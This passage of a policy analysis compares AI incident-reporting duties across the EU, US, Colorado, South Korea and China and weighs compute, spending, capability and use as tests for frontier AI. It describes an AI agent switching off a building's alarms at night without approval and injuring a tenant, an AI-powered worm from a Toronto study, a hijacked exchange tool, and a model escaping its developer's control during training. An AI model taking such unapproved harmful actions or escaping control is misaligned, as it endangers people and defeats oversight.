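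| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, US | Public companies | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors |

#### Data protection and network security in the EU

Whether the GDPR requires a company to report an incident depends on what the attackers saw. In Constantin's account, they took money and credentials and gathered information about an engineer's responsibilities and colleagues. Information about named employees is personal data, so even this could be a breach, but the company would have to notify the authority only if the breach might put those people at risk. The case for notifying both the authority and customers would be much stronger if the hijacked tool had given the attackers customers' identity documents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed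 limiting notices to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organization, or considerable damage to others. An organization may therefore have to report an incident before serious harm has occurred. Accidents can qualify as well as attacks, so a power company could have to report that an AI agent wiped its control records by mistake.

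DORA imposes a similar duty with a shorter deadline, and financial companies follow it instead of NIS2's reporting rules. Suppose an exchange covered by DORA had noticed at 10 a.m. on 20 October that someone had hijacked its AI tool, and had classified the incident as major at noon. It would have had to notify its supervisor by 4 p.m. that day, nine days before the theft. But the law can't help if the company hasn't noticed the intrusion, and nothing in Binance's account suggests that it stopped this one in time.

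Binance may not have had a duty under DORA, which covers crypto firms authorized under the EU's crypto-asset law. Four weeks before the theft, Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026) reported that regulators were looking into whether Binance was operating without this authorization. If so, the strictest reporting deadline in the table would not have applied to it, although it could face penalties for the unlicensed business. *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach* (Ata, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's financial regulator was in close contact with the exchange after the theft.

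#### Critical infrastructure and securities in the US

CIRCIA's reporting duty was still not in effect in November 2026, although Congress passed the law in 2022. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finalize it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and other organizations can report voluntarily.

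The law will cover many owners and operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including financial services. Covington warns in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that the final rule could still materially change who has to report and how. Mascellino notes that many comments on the proposal asked CISA for a narrower scope. So a company that uses AI to run a water plant, for example, can't yet be certain the duty will apply to it.

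The SEC's rule is already in force and applies to public companies in any industry. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). It has four business days to report after deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule doesn't apply to Binance, which is privately held, even though a $6.3 billion theft would be material to almost any company.

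All 50 states also require companies to notify people about breaches of certain kinds of personal information, and some federal laws add duties for health care and finance, according to Merken and Scarcella. These duties apply to the company that suffers the breach, whether it built the AI, bought it or used no AI.

### Colorado's abandoned notice of discrimination

Colorado nearly had a reporting duty specifically for companies that use AI. Its 2024 AI law covered "high-risk" systems that helped make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. If a company discovered that a high-risk system it used had caused algorithmic discrimination, it would have had to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days.

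The duty never took effect. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it before that date with SB 26-189 (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

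Colorado's new law drops the notice to the attorney general. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins states that the law contains no such notice, and *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, lists reports to the attorney general among the things the legislature removed. Guides to the 2024 law that still describe the 90-day duty are therefore out of date.

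The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. Developers must give deployers documentation that covers matters such as known harmful uses and limitations. Deployers must keep records, tell consumers about the technology, and disclose more to people who have been the subject of a decision. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but would normally learn of discrimination only from a complaint or an investigation.

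Under Colorado's 2024 law, the hotel chain whose hiring tool rejected 300 applicants because of their ethnicity would have had to report this to the attorney general within 90 days. The new law does not require it to tell the state. The chain would still owe the applicants whatever notices the law requires about the decisions, and it could face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The legislature also removed a duty that could have turned one customer's complaint into a warning to others. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the 2024 law required developers to disclose known discrimination risks to the attorney general and deployers within 90 days of discovery. A credible report from one deployer could have started that period. If the hotel chain had complained to its vendor, the vendor would have had to warn its other customers that the tool might be rejecting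 their applicants too. The law didn't require the chain to complain, but the chain would have had good reason to, since it needed the vendor to fix the tool.

### Harm outside regulated sectors, and near misses

These rules would probably not require a report in the boiler case, because the landlord doesn't run a driverless vehicle or a hospital, and nobody broke into its systems. If the cold had instead put an on-duty caretaker in hospital, US workplace-safety law would normally require the caretaker's employer to report it within 24 hours. The same mistake by the agent could therefore create a duty to report if it injured an employee but not if it injured a tenant.

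Shops, schools, property managers and many other businesses may have to report an AI failure if it exposes personal data or injures a worker, but not because it harmed a customer. The EU's AI Act will fill part of this gap for high-risk systems, but will leave many incidents to existing sector rules.

Near misses mostly go unreported even in regulated sectors. NHTSA requires a report if a driverless car scrapes a lamp post, but not if the car runs a red light and misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres. The agency can investigate incidents that don't involve a crash, but it has to learn of them some other way. A hospital does not have to report a malfunction that harms no one. NIS2 lets organizations report near misses voluntarily, and CISA also accepts voluntary reports.

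The June infection at Binance was the start of a five-month attack, but it probably looked minor at the time because Binance removed the malware and had lost no money. A regulator that received many reports of similar infections might have noticed that someone was targeting the engineers who look after exchanges' wallets. But companies clean malware off computers every day, and a duty to report every case would make the important ones hard to find.

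### Reports that leave out the AI or never reach its developer

A regulator can receive a report on time without learning that AI was involved. NHTSA largely avoids this problem because its order is about automated driving and its form has a field for the version of the vehicle's driving system. A hospital reporting to the FDA identifies the device, so the agency can work out whether it contains AI, but the hospital may describe the event only as a missed diagnosis.

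Cyber incident reports are more likely to leave the AI out. The form that CISA introduced on 9 November covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and uses a standard framework, MITRE ATT&CK, to describe attackers' behaviour. Mascellino mentions no new question about AI. A company in Binance's position could truthfully report a fake job interview, malware and stolen credentials without mentioning the AI tool. An SEC filing could also leave the tool out, unless its role was important to investors. A later search of these reports for AI incidents would then miss the case.

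The model's developer may not hear about the incident either. Of the rules described here, only the FDA's expressly requires a company to report harm to the manufacturer of the product it used. But if the manufacturer built the device on another company's model, the hospital doesn't have to tell that company.

The GDPR requires a supplier that suffers a breach to tell the customer whose data it held. Under DORA, financial companies' contracts must require technology suppliers to help when an incident affects the service they provide. These rules work when the customer needs information from the supplier, as it does when a supplier loses data. But when an AI tool fails on a customer's premises, the customer often has the information that the supplier needs. If the model behind Binance's tool had a flaw that made it easy to hijack, none of the laws in the table would require Binance to tell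 the company that trained the model, and other customers could go on using it without knowing about the flaw.

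## Duties on AI service operators in South Korea and China

South Korea and China both regulate companies that offer services built on someone else's AI, as well as the companies that train it. Only China's AI rules require these service companies to report anything to the government, and they must report illegal content and illegal use rather than accidents. South Korea requires accident reports only from developers of very large models, and its deadlines for those reports were still in draft in August 2026.

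### Two kinds of AI business operator in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes duties on "AI business operators". *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes two kinds. A development operator develops AI and provides it to others, and a use operator uses that AI to provide products or services. Anyone who receives an AI product or service is a "user" and has no duties under the Act.

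The Ministry of Science and ICT interprets "use operator" more narrowly than the EU's "deployer" because it worried about burdening every industry. Its guideline treats a company that only uses AI inside its own business as a user rather than a use operator. The hotel chain with the discriminatory hiring tool would therefore be a user in South Korea, and the act would protect it from its vendor. Under the EU's deployer duty, the same chain will have to report the discrimination.

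Park thinks this interpretation is wrong, because the words "by use of" fit a deployer better than a reseller and the legislature modelled the act on the EU's. The ministry's guideline doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could agree with Park. Park isn't neutral, having sat on the presidential council that called for the act to change. But even if Park is right, the hotel chain would have to manage risks and keep records, among other duties, but wouldn't have to report incidents.

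According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the category of developer includes companies that modify a system in ways that significantly affect its performance. A company that outsources development may also count as a developer if it has enough control over the design.

### The compute tier and its safety duties

Article 32 contains the act's safety duties. Under the enforcement decree, they apply only to AI that meets three conditions:

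- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The decree's 10^26 threshold is the same as in the US state laws, but it applies to AI systems in general, not only general-purpose models. It could therefore cover a huge protein-prediction model. To be covered, a system above the threshold must also meet the other two conditions, and both are open to interpretation. The phrase "the most advanced" has the same problem here as in the G7 code.

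The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to "AI-related safety accidents", and send the ministry the results of this work. Article 32 refers to AI business operators in general, but Park shows that the ministry assigns these duties to development operators, so a company that only rents a frontier model doesn't have them.

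Nothing in Article 32 sets a deadline for reporting a particular accident. The ministry proposed deadlines in a draft notice, which BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, criticized on 24 August. The developer would send three reports:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The incident has occurred | 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Initial response | 7 days after the first report |
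| Cause, scale of harm, remedies and plan to prevent a repeat | 15 days after the first report |

It is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted the notice, so these deadlines may not be law.

The draft defines an incident as a case in which, because of a malfunction or a similar cause, a risk to someone's life, body or fundamental rights "is actually realized" or serious harm to public safety arises. This would leave out most near misses but could still cover far more than California's law, because fundamental rights under South Korea's constitution include privacy, equality and property. BSA fears that companies would have to report minor errors such as inaccurate answers, and that some would assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. It wants the ministry to limit reports to specified harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

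BSA also objects that developers may not learn of an incident unless their customers tell them. This is a weak argument against the 24-hour deadline, because the 24 hours would start only when the developer became aware of the incident. The objection better supports requiring customers to tell developers about incidents, which BSA doesn't propose.

### Modifiers under the draft notice

The draft would also bind an operator whose "substantial modification" brings a model into the compute tier. All training-related computation would count, including fine-tuning, unless it did not contribute substantially to the model's capabilities. If two companies each put 6×10^25 operations into the same model, the second would have to report incidents under the South Korean draft, provided the model met the other two conditions. Under California's law, it might be that nobody would have to report them.

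The same rule could be harsh on a company that made a small change to a model just below the line:

9.9×10^25 + 10^24 = 10^26 operations.

This modifier contributed only 1% of the total compute but could bear all the safety duties, leaving the original developer with none. In the EU, a modifier would normally take on duties only if it used more than a third of the original compute. The South Korean modifier might be exempt because of the word "substantial", but the draft doesn't define it. BSA points out that the modifier would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the training data or test results. It reasonably suggests limiting a modifier's duties to the risks from its own changes.

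A model trained with 3×10^26 operations is already in the tier before a start-up adds another 10^23, so the start-up doesn't bring it in. The start-up could still count as a developer if its changes significantly affected the system's performance.

Fines under the act can't exceed 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry is suspending fines and most investigations for the first year, except in cases such as loss of life. A working group the ministry launched in March 2026 is reviewing the act. According to BSA, the group is expected to consider whether training compute is still a suitable test and who should bear the safety duties.

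### High-impact AI is a separate category

CSET's translation of South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines "high-impact AI" as AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that is used in a listed area. The areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans and student assessment. The definition does not depend on training compute.

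South Korea and the EU both regulate some AI by technical thresholds and some by its use. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that Article 32 of the act covers the compute tier, Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, and one system can fall under both. Some guides to the act blur these categories. For example, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* says that the EU regulates AI by its use, while South Korea applies technical thresholds.

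Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human oversight, keep records, and be able to explain the system's results as far as technically feasible. Under the ministry's guideline, they should also monitor the system and respond to problems, but Articles 33 to 35 don't require them to notify the government of an incident.

Few operators have even these duties. The ministry's guideline covers hiring tools only if the hiring is fully automated, and Asia News Network reported that the government thought no domestic service yet qualified as high-impact. That could change because the government was revising the guideline to make the criteria more specific, as Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) reported in September.

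### China's rules for generative AI services

China's main rules on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 and contain no compute threshold. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that uses generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover the landlord with the boiler agent.

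Article 22 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, unofficial translation reproduced by AGORA) defines providers as organizations and individuals that "use generative AI technology to provide generative AI services", including through programmable interfaces. "Generative AI technology" includes models, and the definition doesn't require the provider to have trained one. A company that offers the public a chatbot running on someone else's model is therefore a provider. The company that supplies the model through an interface may be one too, in which case both have duties.

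Article 14 requires a provider to report two things:

- If it discovers illegal content, it must promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to "the relevant departments in charge".
- If it discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must respond with measures such as a warning, restrictions or suspension, keep the records, and report to the same departments.

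Article 14 doesn't specify which authority receives the report or set a deadline in hours. The departments that oversee these services include the internet regulator, the police, and those responsible for education, industry and broadcasting. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but Article 14 introduces retraining with "such as", so the company can probably change its filters or instructions instead.

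These duties focus on what an AI service produces and how people use it, not on harm. A provider might have to report illegal political text that nobody read, but not a lawful answer that led to an injury. Users also have the right, but no duty, to complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the law.

Park lists later rules that took effect on 1 September 2025, but they concern labelling AI-generated content, not reporting accidents. A group of Chinese scholars proposed a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

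### China's deadlines for cybersecurity incidents

China has separate rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which have applied since 1 November 2025 whether or not AI was involved. They bind all network operators in China, including foreign ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). This includes many ordinary businesses, since China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* says that companies selling services online must report.

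China has four grades of incident: general, relatively large, major and especially major. An operator must report once an incident reaches the "relatively large" grade, for example because the personal information of more than a million citizens has leaked. The deadline depends on the operator:

| Operator | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour |
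| Other network operators | 4 hours |

A fuller report must follow. The rules don't specify when the period starts, but according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, it probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. Even the four-hour limit is much shorter than the 72 hours that New York will give a frontier developer.

Smaller incidents may still require a report. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties are in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and that the new rules added no substantive ones. A shop that leaked 50,000 customers' details might therefore fall below the million-person example but still have to give notice under the personal information law.

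### A shop with a rented chatbot

Suppose an online kitchenware shop sells to customers in both countries. Its customer-service chatbot runs on a model that the shop rents from a developer and hasn't changed.

In South Korea, the shop is probably a use operator, because ZwillGen counts companies that use off-the-shelf AI to provide services as use operators. The ministry's guideline makes this less certain. It excludes companies that use AI only internally, but customers talk to this chatbot directly. As a use operator, the shop would have to tell customers that the service uses generative AI, which it could do on the chat screen. Customer service isn't one of the listed high-impact areas. Even if the rented model took 3×10^26 operations to train, the safety duties would fall on its developer.

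In China, the shop is a provider of generative AI services because it offers the public a chatbot that generates text. It probably doesn't need a government security assessment. The final rules require one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, although an early draft would have required one from every provider before launch (Library of Congress, 2023).

The shop's duties to report would depend on what went wrong:

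| Event | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's AI and cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wrongly says a glass dish is safe on a gas flame, and the dish shatters and cuts a customer | No report from the shop | Probably no report |
| The chatbot produces illegal content | No report from the shop | Report to the relevant departments |
| A customer uses the chatbot to write scam messages | No report from the shop | Restrict the customer, keep records and report |
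| Hackers use the chatbot to steal 1.2 million Chinese customers' personal details | No report from the shop | Report within four hours |

The broken dish is the least certain case in China. The 2023 rules prohibit "fake and harmful information", and the chatbot's advice was both false and harmful. But the phrase ends a list that includes subversion, terrorism and obscenity, so it more likely refers to deliberate falsehoods or rumours than to mistaken advice about cookware.

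In South Korea, the model's developer might also have to report the accident under the draft notice, if the model is in the compute tier and the wrong answer counts as a malfunction. The 24-hour reporting period would start when the developer learned of the injury. But Articles 31 to 35 of the South Korean act don't require the shop to tell the developer about the injury, and neither do China's 2023 rules.

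Under China's deadline, the shop would have to report the theft within four hours of discovering it, probably before it knew how the hackers had manipulated the chatbot. South Korea's data-protection law could also require a notice if the hackers had taken South Korean customers' details, but the same duty would apply to a shop with no chatbot.

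## Compute, spending, capability and use as tests of advanced AI

The kitchenware shop's duties differ between South Korea and China partly because the two countries use different tests. The laws and bills use four kinds of test: training compute, the size or spending of the company, what the model can do, and what people use it for. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the legal terms for the most advanced AI are not synonymous, so a company can be covered under one term but not another.

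| | Compute | Company size or spending | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Arithmetic used in training | Money earned or spent | What the model can do | Purpose and setting of the system |
| Who can check it | The developer; outsiders mostly estimate | The company and its auditors | Anyone with access to the model and a good test | The company that uses the system, and inspectors |
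| When a company learns that it is covered | Before the main training run | As its accounts add up | After testing the model | When it chooses or changes the use |
| Whom it wrongly includes | Developers of large but mediocre models | Big spenders with harmless AI | Developers of models that do well only on tests | Users of simple, safe tools in a listed area |
| Whom it wrongly leaves out | Developers of small, efficient models | Small firms with dangerous models | Developers of models with abilities that tests miss | Users of dangerous systems outside the listed areas |

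### The case for compute

Training compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The largest training runs cost at least tens of millions of dollars, and some cost hundreds of millions, so a high compute threshold spares small firms without a separate exemption.

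A developer also learns early that the threshold will cover it, because it has to arrange the chips before training starts. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can track the same resources from outside. They can also use "scaling laws", regular relationships researchers have found between compute and performance, to predict roughly how capable the new model will be.

Early notice matters for incident reporting because a model can escape its developer's control during training, before anyone has finished testing what it can do. If the duty to report depended on those tests, the developer might not know that it applied.

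Compute is harder to verify than CSET suggests for anyone except the developer. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, often has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores because the developer hasn't published enough detail. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a frontier model from a small one, but not to decide whether a model near a compute threshold exceeds it.

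More compute doesn't always produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025. Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models also reached that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relies on Epoch's data but gives lower figures for May 2026: three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

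The two sources also disagree about individual models. CSIS puts GPT-4.5 above 10^26, while Epoch's list gives it 6.4×10^25. An error of Epoch's usual size could move that estimate across California's threshold. Epoch's list also has a "speculative" estimate of 1.5×10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which isn't among CSIS's three.

Both counts are probably far too low for December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives median projections of 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80. These projections count each large training run once, so they leave out fine-tuned versions that a law might count separately. Only three models above 10^26 were known in May 2026, well short of the projected 10, but this could be because developers had not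 disclosed their compute.

The number should keep rising because the largest training runs keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run in two years will use 25 times as much compute as the largest today.

Epoch concludes that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models. Large numbers should be easier to handle with incident reporting than with audits, because a developer with no incidents files no reports.

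### Cheaper training and distillation

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

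The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a capability that now requires 10^26 operations to require only 10^25:

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, low end | 2 times | 40 months |
| International AI Safety Report, high end | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

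MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights, and Epoch warns that such estimates are often based on only a few models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used a different method, estimating an improvement of about threefold a year from the falling price of using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, governments will first have to lower their compute thresholds, and people will then be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics processor (GPU) were enough to train such a model, regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible.

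There is some evidence that small developers will catch up more slowly than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older network design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch cites, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. A developer with little compute would therefore miss much of the gain.

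But the paper extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18. Epoch also points out that the paper leaves out gains from better data. Even if progress is only twofold a year, the computation needed for a capability that requires 10^26 operations today would fall to the EU's threshold in a little over three years.

Distillation can reduce compute much faster. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took only about 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 3×10^26 operations, the student would need

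0.03 × 3×10^26 = 9×10^24 operations,

which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The ratio may be different for today's much larger models, but it wouldn't have to be nearly this good for a student to fall below 10^26.

New York's legislature dropped its test for distilled models. CSIS thinks legislators probably realized that other techniques could also produce small but powerful models, which a distillation test would miss. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* reports that the White House and Congress have begun to act on "distillation attacks". One proposal is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, so the concern seems to be companies that copy a rival's model without permission. Such measures would presumably not affect a developer that distils its own model.

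### Compute spent after training, and agents

None of the compute thresholds counts the computation a model does when someone uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that newer methods improve a model's capabilities after training by having it do more computation on a problem.

Adding this computation to the total wouldn't help much. Suppose that the invented model with 400 billion parameters, which took 3.6×10^25 operations to train, generates 10 million tokens while working on a hard task. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes

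2 × (4×10^11) × 10^7 = 8×10^18 operations.

That is less than a four-millionth of the training compute. The extra work could determine whether the model succeeds at something dangerous, but it would hardly change the total. This kind of computing is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity available to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

An agent's danger also depends on its tools and permissions. If the software firm had required a person's approval before the boiler agent could silence an alarm, the tenant might not have gone to hospital, even with the same model and training compute.

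In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions reported that a small, publicly available model running on a single GPU could power a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The worm adapted its attacks to each machine. In 15 trials on an isolated test network, it spread to 62% of the machines on average. The researchers had given the machines common weaknesses, so this figure doesn't predict how far the worm would spread on a real network.

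A model that fits on one GPU probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train, so the state frontier laws wouldn't require a report about a worm like this. The worm also used no AI company's platform, so the model's developer would have had no chance to notice it or shut it off.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large AI developers as a whole, not particular models or uses. Coverage would depend on a company's annual spending on AI research and development or on compute.

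A company-wide test would avoid several problems with a compute test. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents ran on both a released model and a prototype. A law that covered the company would apply to both without anyone working out how much compute each had taken. It would also cover a small model that a large developer had distilled from a bigger one.

Spending is easier to check than compute because companies already keep accounts, and a company can predict when it will reach the threshold. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act, the spending total would be updated on the first day of each month, so a lab that spent a steady $40 million a month on AI would reach the $1 billion threshold after 25 months.

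Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that tying coverage to research and development spending would spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The spending test does spare them the heavier duties, but it does not apply to incident reporting.

The definition of spending also needs care. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a project uses, including abandoned work, except work done only to reduce risks to society. It argues that other exclusions would let developers hide much of their development from regulators. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation, so a lab just below $1 billion could stay in a lower tier by cutting its safety tests.

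King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, objects to requiring both high revenue and high spending for the bill's top tier, because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything. King would place a company in the top tier if it met either threshold, but that would include a supermarket group with large sales that trained one frontier model. Using only the spending threshold would avoid both problems.

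The main argument against a company test is that a company that spends little can still release a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026) reported that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A small firm can therefore take a nearly state-of-the-art model that someone else paid to train and modify it cheaply.

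Training from scratch is getting cheaper too. Epoch's *Trends in AI* shows that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. If that continues, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $45 million in two years. If developers also need only a third as much compute each year for the same capability, the cost will fall to

$100 million ÷ (1.49 × 3)^2 ≈ $5 million.

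A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, is meant to cover inexpensive models from big labs but not from small firms. According to CSIS, it would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months.

Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In the veto message, which CSIS quotes, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. In comments on a draft report that Newsom had commissioned, LawAI agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable to company-level ones for now.

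A spending test works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one, because it would cover the smaller models of large developers while the compute threshold would still cover a new company that trained a very large model.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures a model's abilities directly, while compute only approximates them. King suggests adding such a test to the FRONTIER Act. The Department of Commerce would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that scored high enough on any of them would count as a frontier model, however little compute went into it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop a definition based on capabilities.

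Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the capabilities that matter most. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and finds no agreed evaluation methods for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control or AI that improves itself. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

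Existing tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Epoch notes that some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are in practice. Guan and colleagues cite earlier studies that had judged models small enough to run on one GPU too weak to pose a serious cyber threat. In the Toronto trials, the software around the model made up for much of what the model didn't know, so a test of the model alone could have missed the danger.

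A law could also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since a high score would bring new duties.

Another choice is whether to compare a model with other models or with a fixed level of danger. The EU, the G7 and the Frontier Model Forum all compare models with each other to some extent, so an ageing model may stop counting as advanced. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. A fixed level of danger avoids this problem, although more models will reach it every year.

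Officials may already be making judgements of this kind without a published test. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't tell in advance whether a model will meet an unpublished standard.

The lack of agreed measurements is a strong reason not to rely on capability alone. It matters less if a capability test can only add models to those a compute threshold already covers, as in King's proposal. A poor benchmark would then miss some small models, but the threshold would still cover the large ones.

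### Autonomy, context and tools

Simple systems can do serious harm in the wrong setting. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* cites low-compute algorithms in education and government, and argues that a system's design, purpose and context determine its risk. The EU's rules on high-risk systems follow this reasoning. An employer can tell that it is using a tool to screen job applicants without knowing how the model was trained.

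A list of uses can miss some because somebody has to write it in advance. The EU's list includes a modest program that ranks job applicants but probably not the boiler agent.

Matias and Zhang (2026) propose criteria that don't need such a list in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab in response to New York's law. They argue that compute thresholds can't account for AI agents, and that autonomy, deployment context and tool use would better measure risk. They cite the Toronto worm as more worrying than the breach of Hugging Face. They also note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments.

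The boiler agent would raise concern on all three criteria. It acted at night without anyone's approval, it controlled the heating in people's homes, and it could switch off the alarms that would have alerted someone. A chatbot that could only answer questions about opening hours would be of little concern, even if it ran on a model a hundred times larger.

The landlord or an inspector could also check most of this without knowing anything about the model's training, by looking at which systems the agent could control and which actions needed approval. But whether the landlord was covered could change whenever someone adjusted a setting. If an employee gave the agent access to the alarms, the landlord might become covered without realizing it.

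The criteria could also cover far too many companies. Matias and Zhang note that Muse, Meta's agent system, reached more than four million users soon after its release in September. Many agents browse the web or control a computer, so a rule covering every agent with such tools would include a huge number of harmless ones. In the summary of their memo, Matias and Zhang don't specify how much autonomy is too much or which tools matter, and a law would have to.

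The law could limit the numbers by requiring all three criteria together. An agent would count only if it could act without approval, in a setting where mistakes could injure people or cause major losses, using tools that could cause that harm. This would cover the boiler agent but leave out one that books restaurant tables. Criminals still won't report their own worms, whichever test the law uses.

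### Who can change the thresholds

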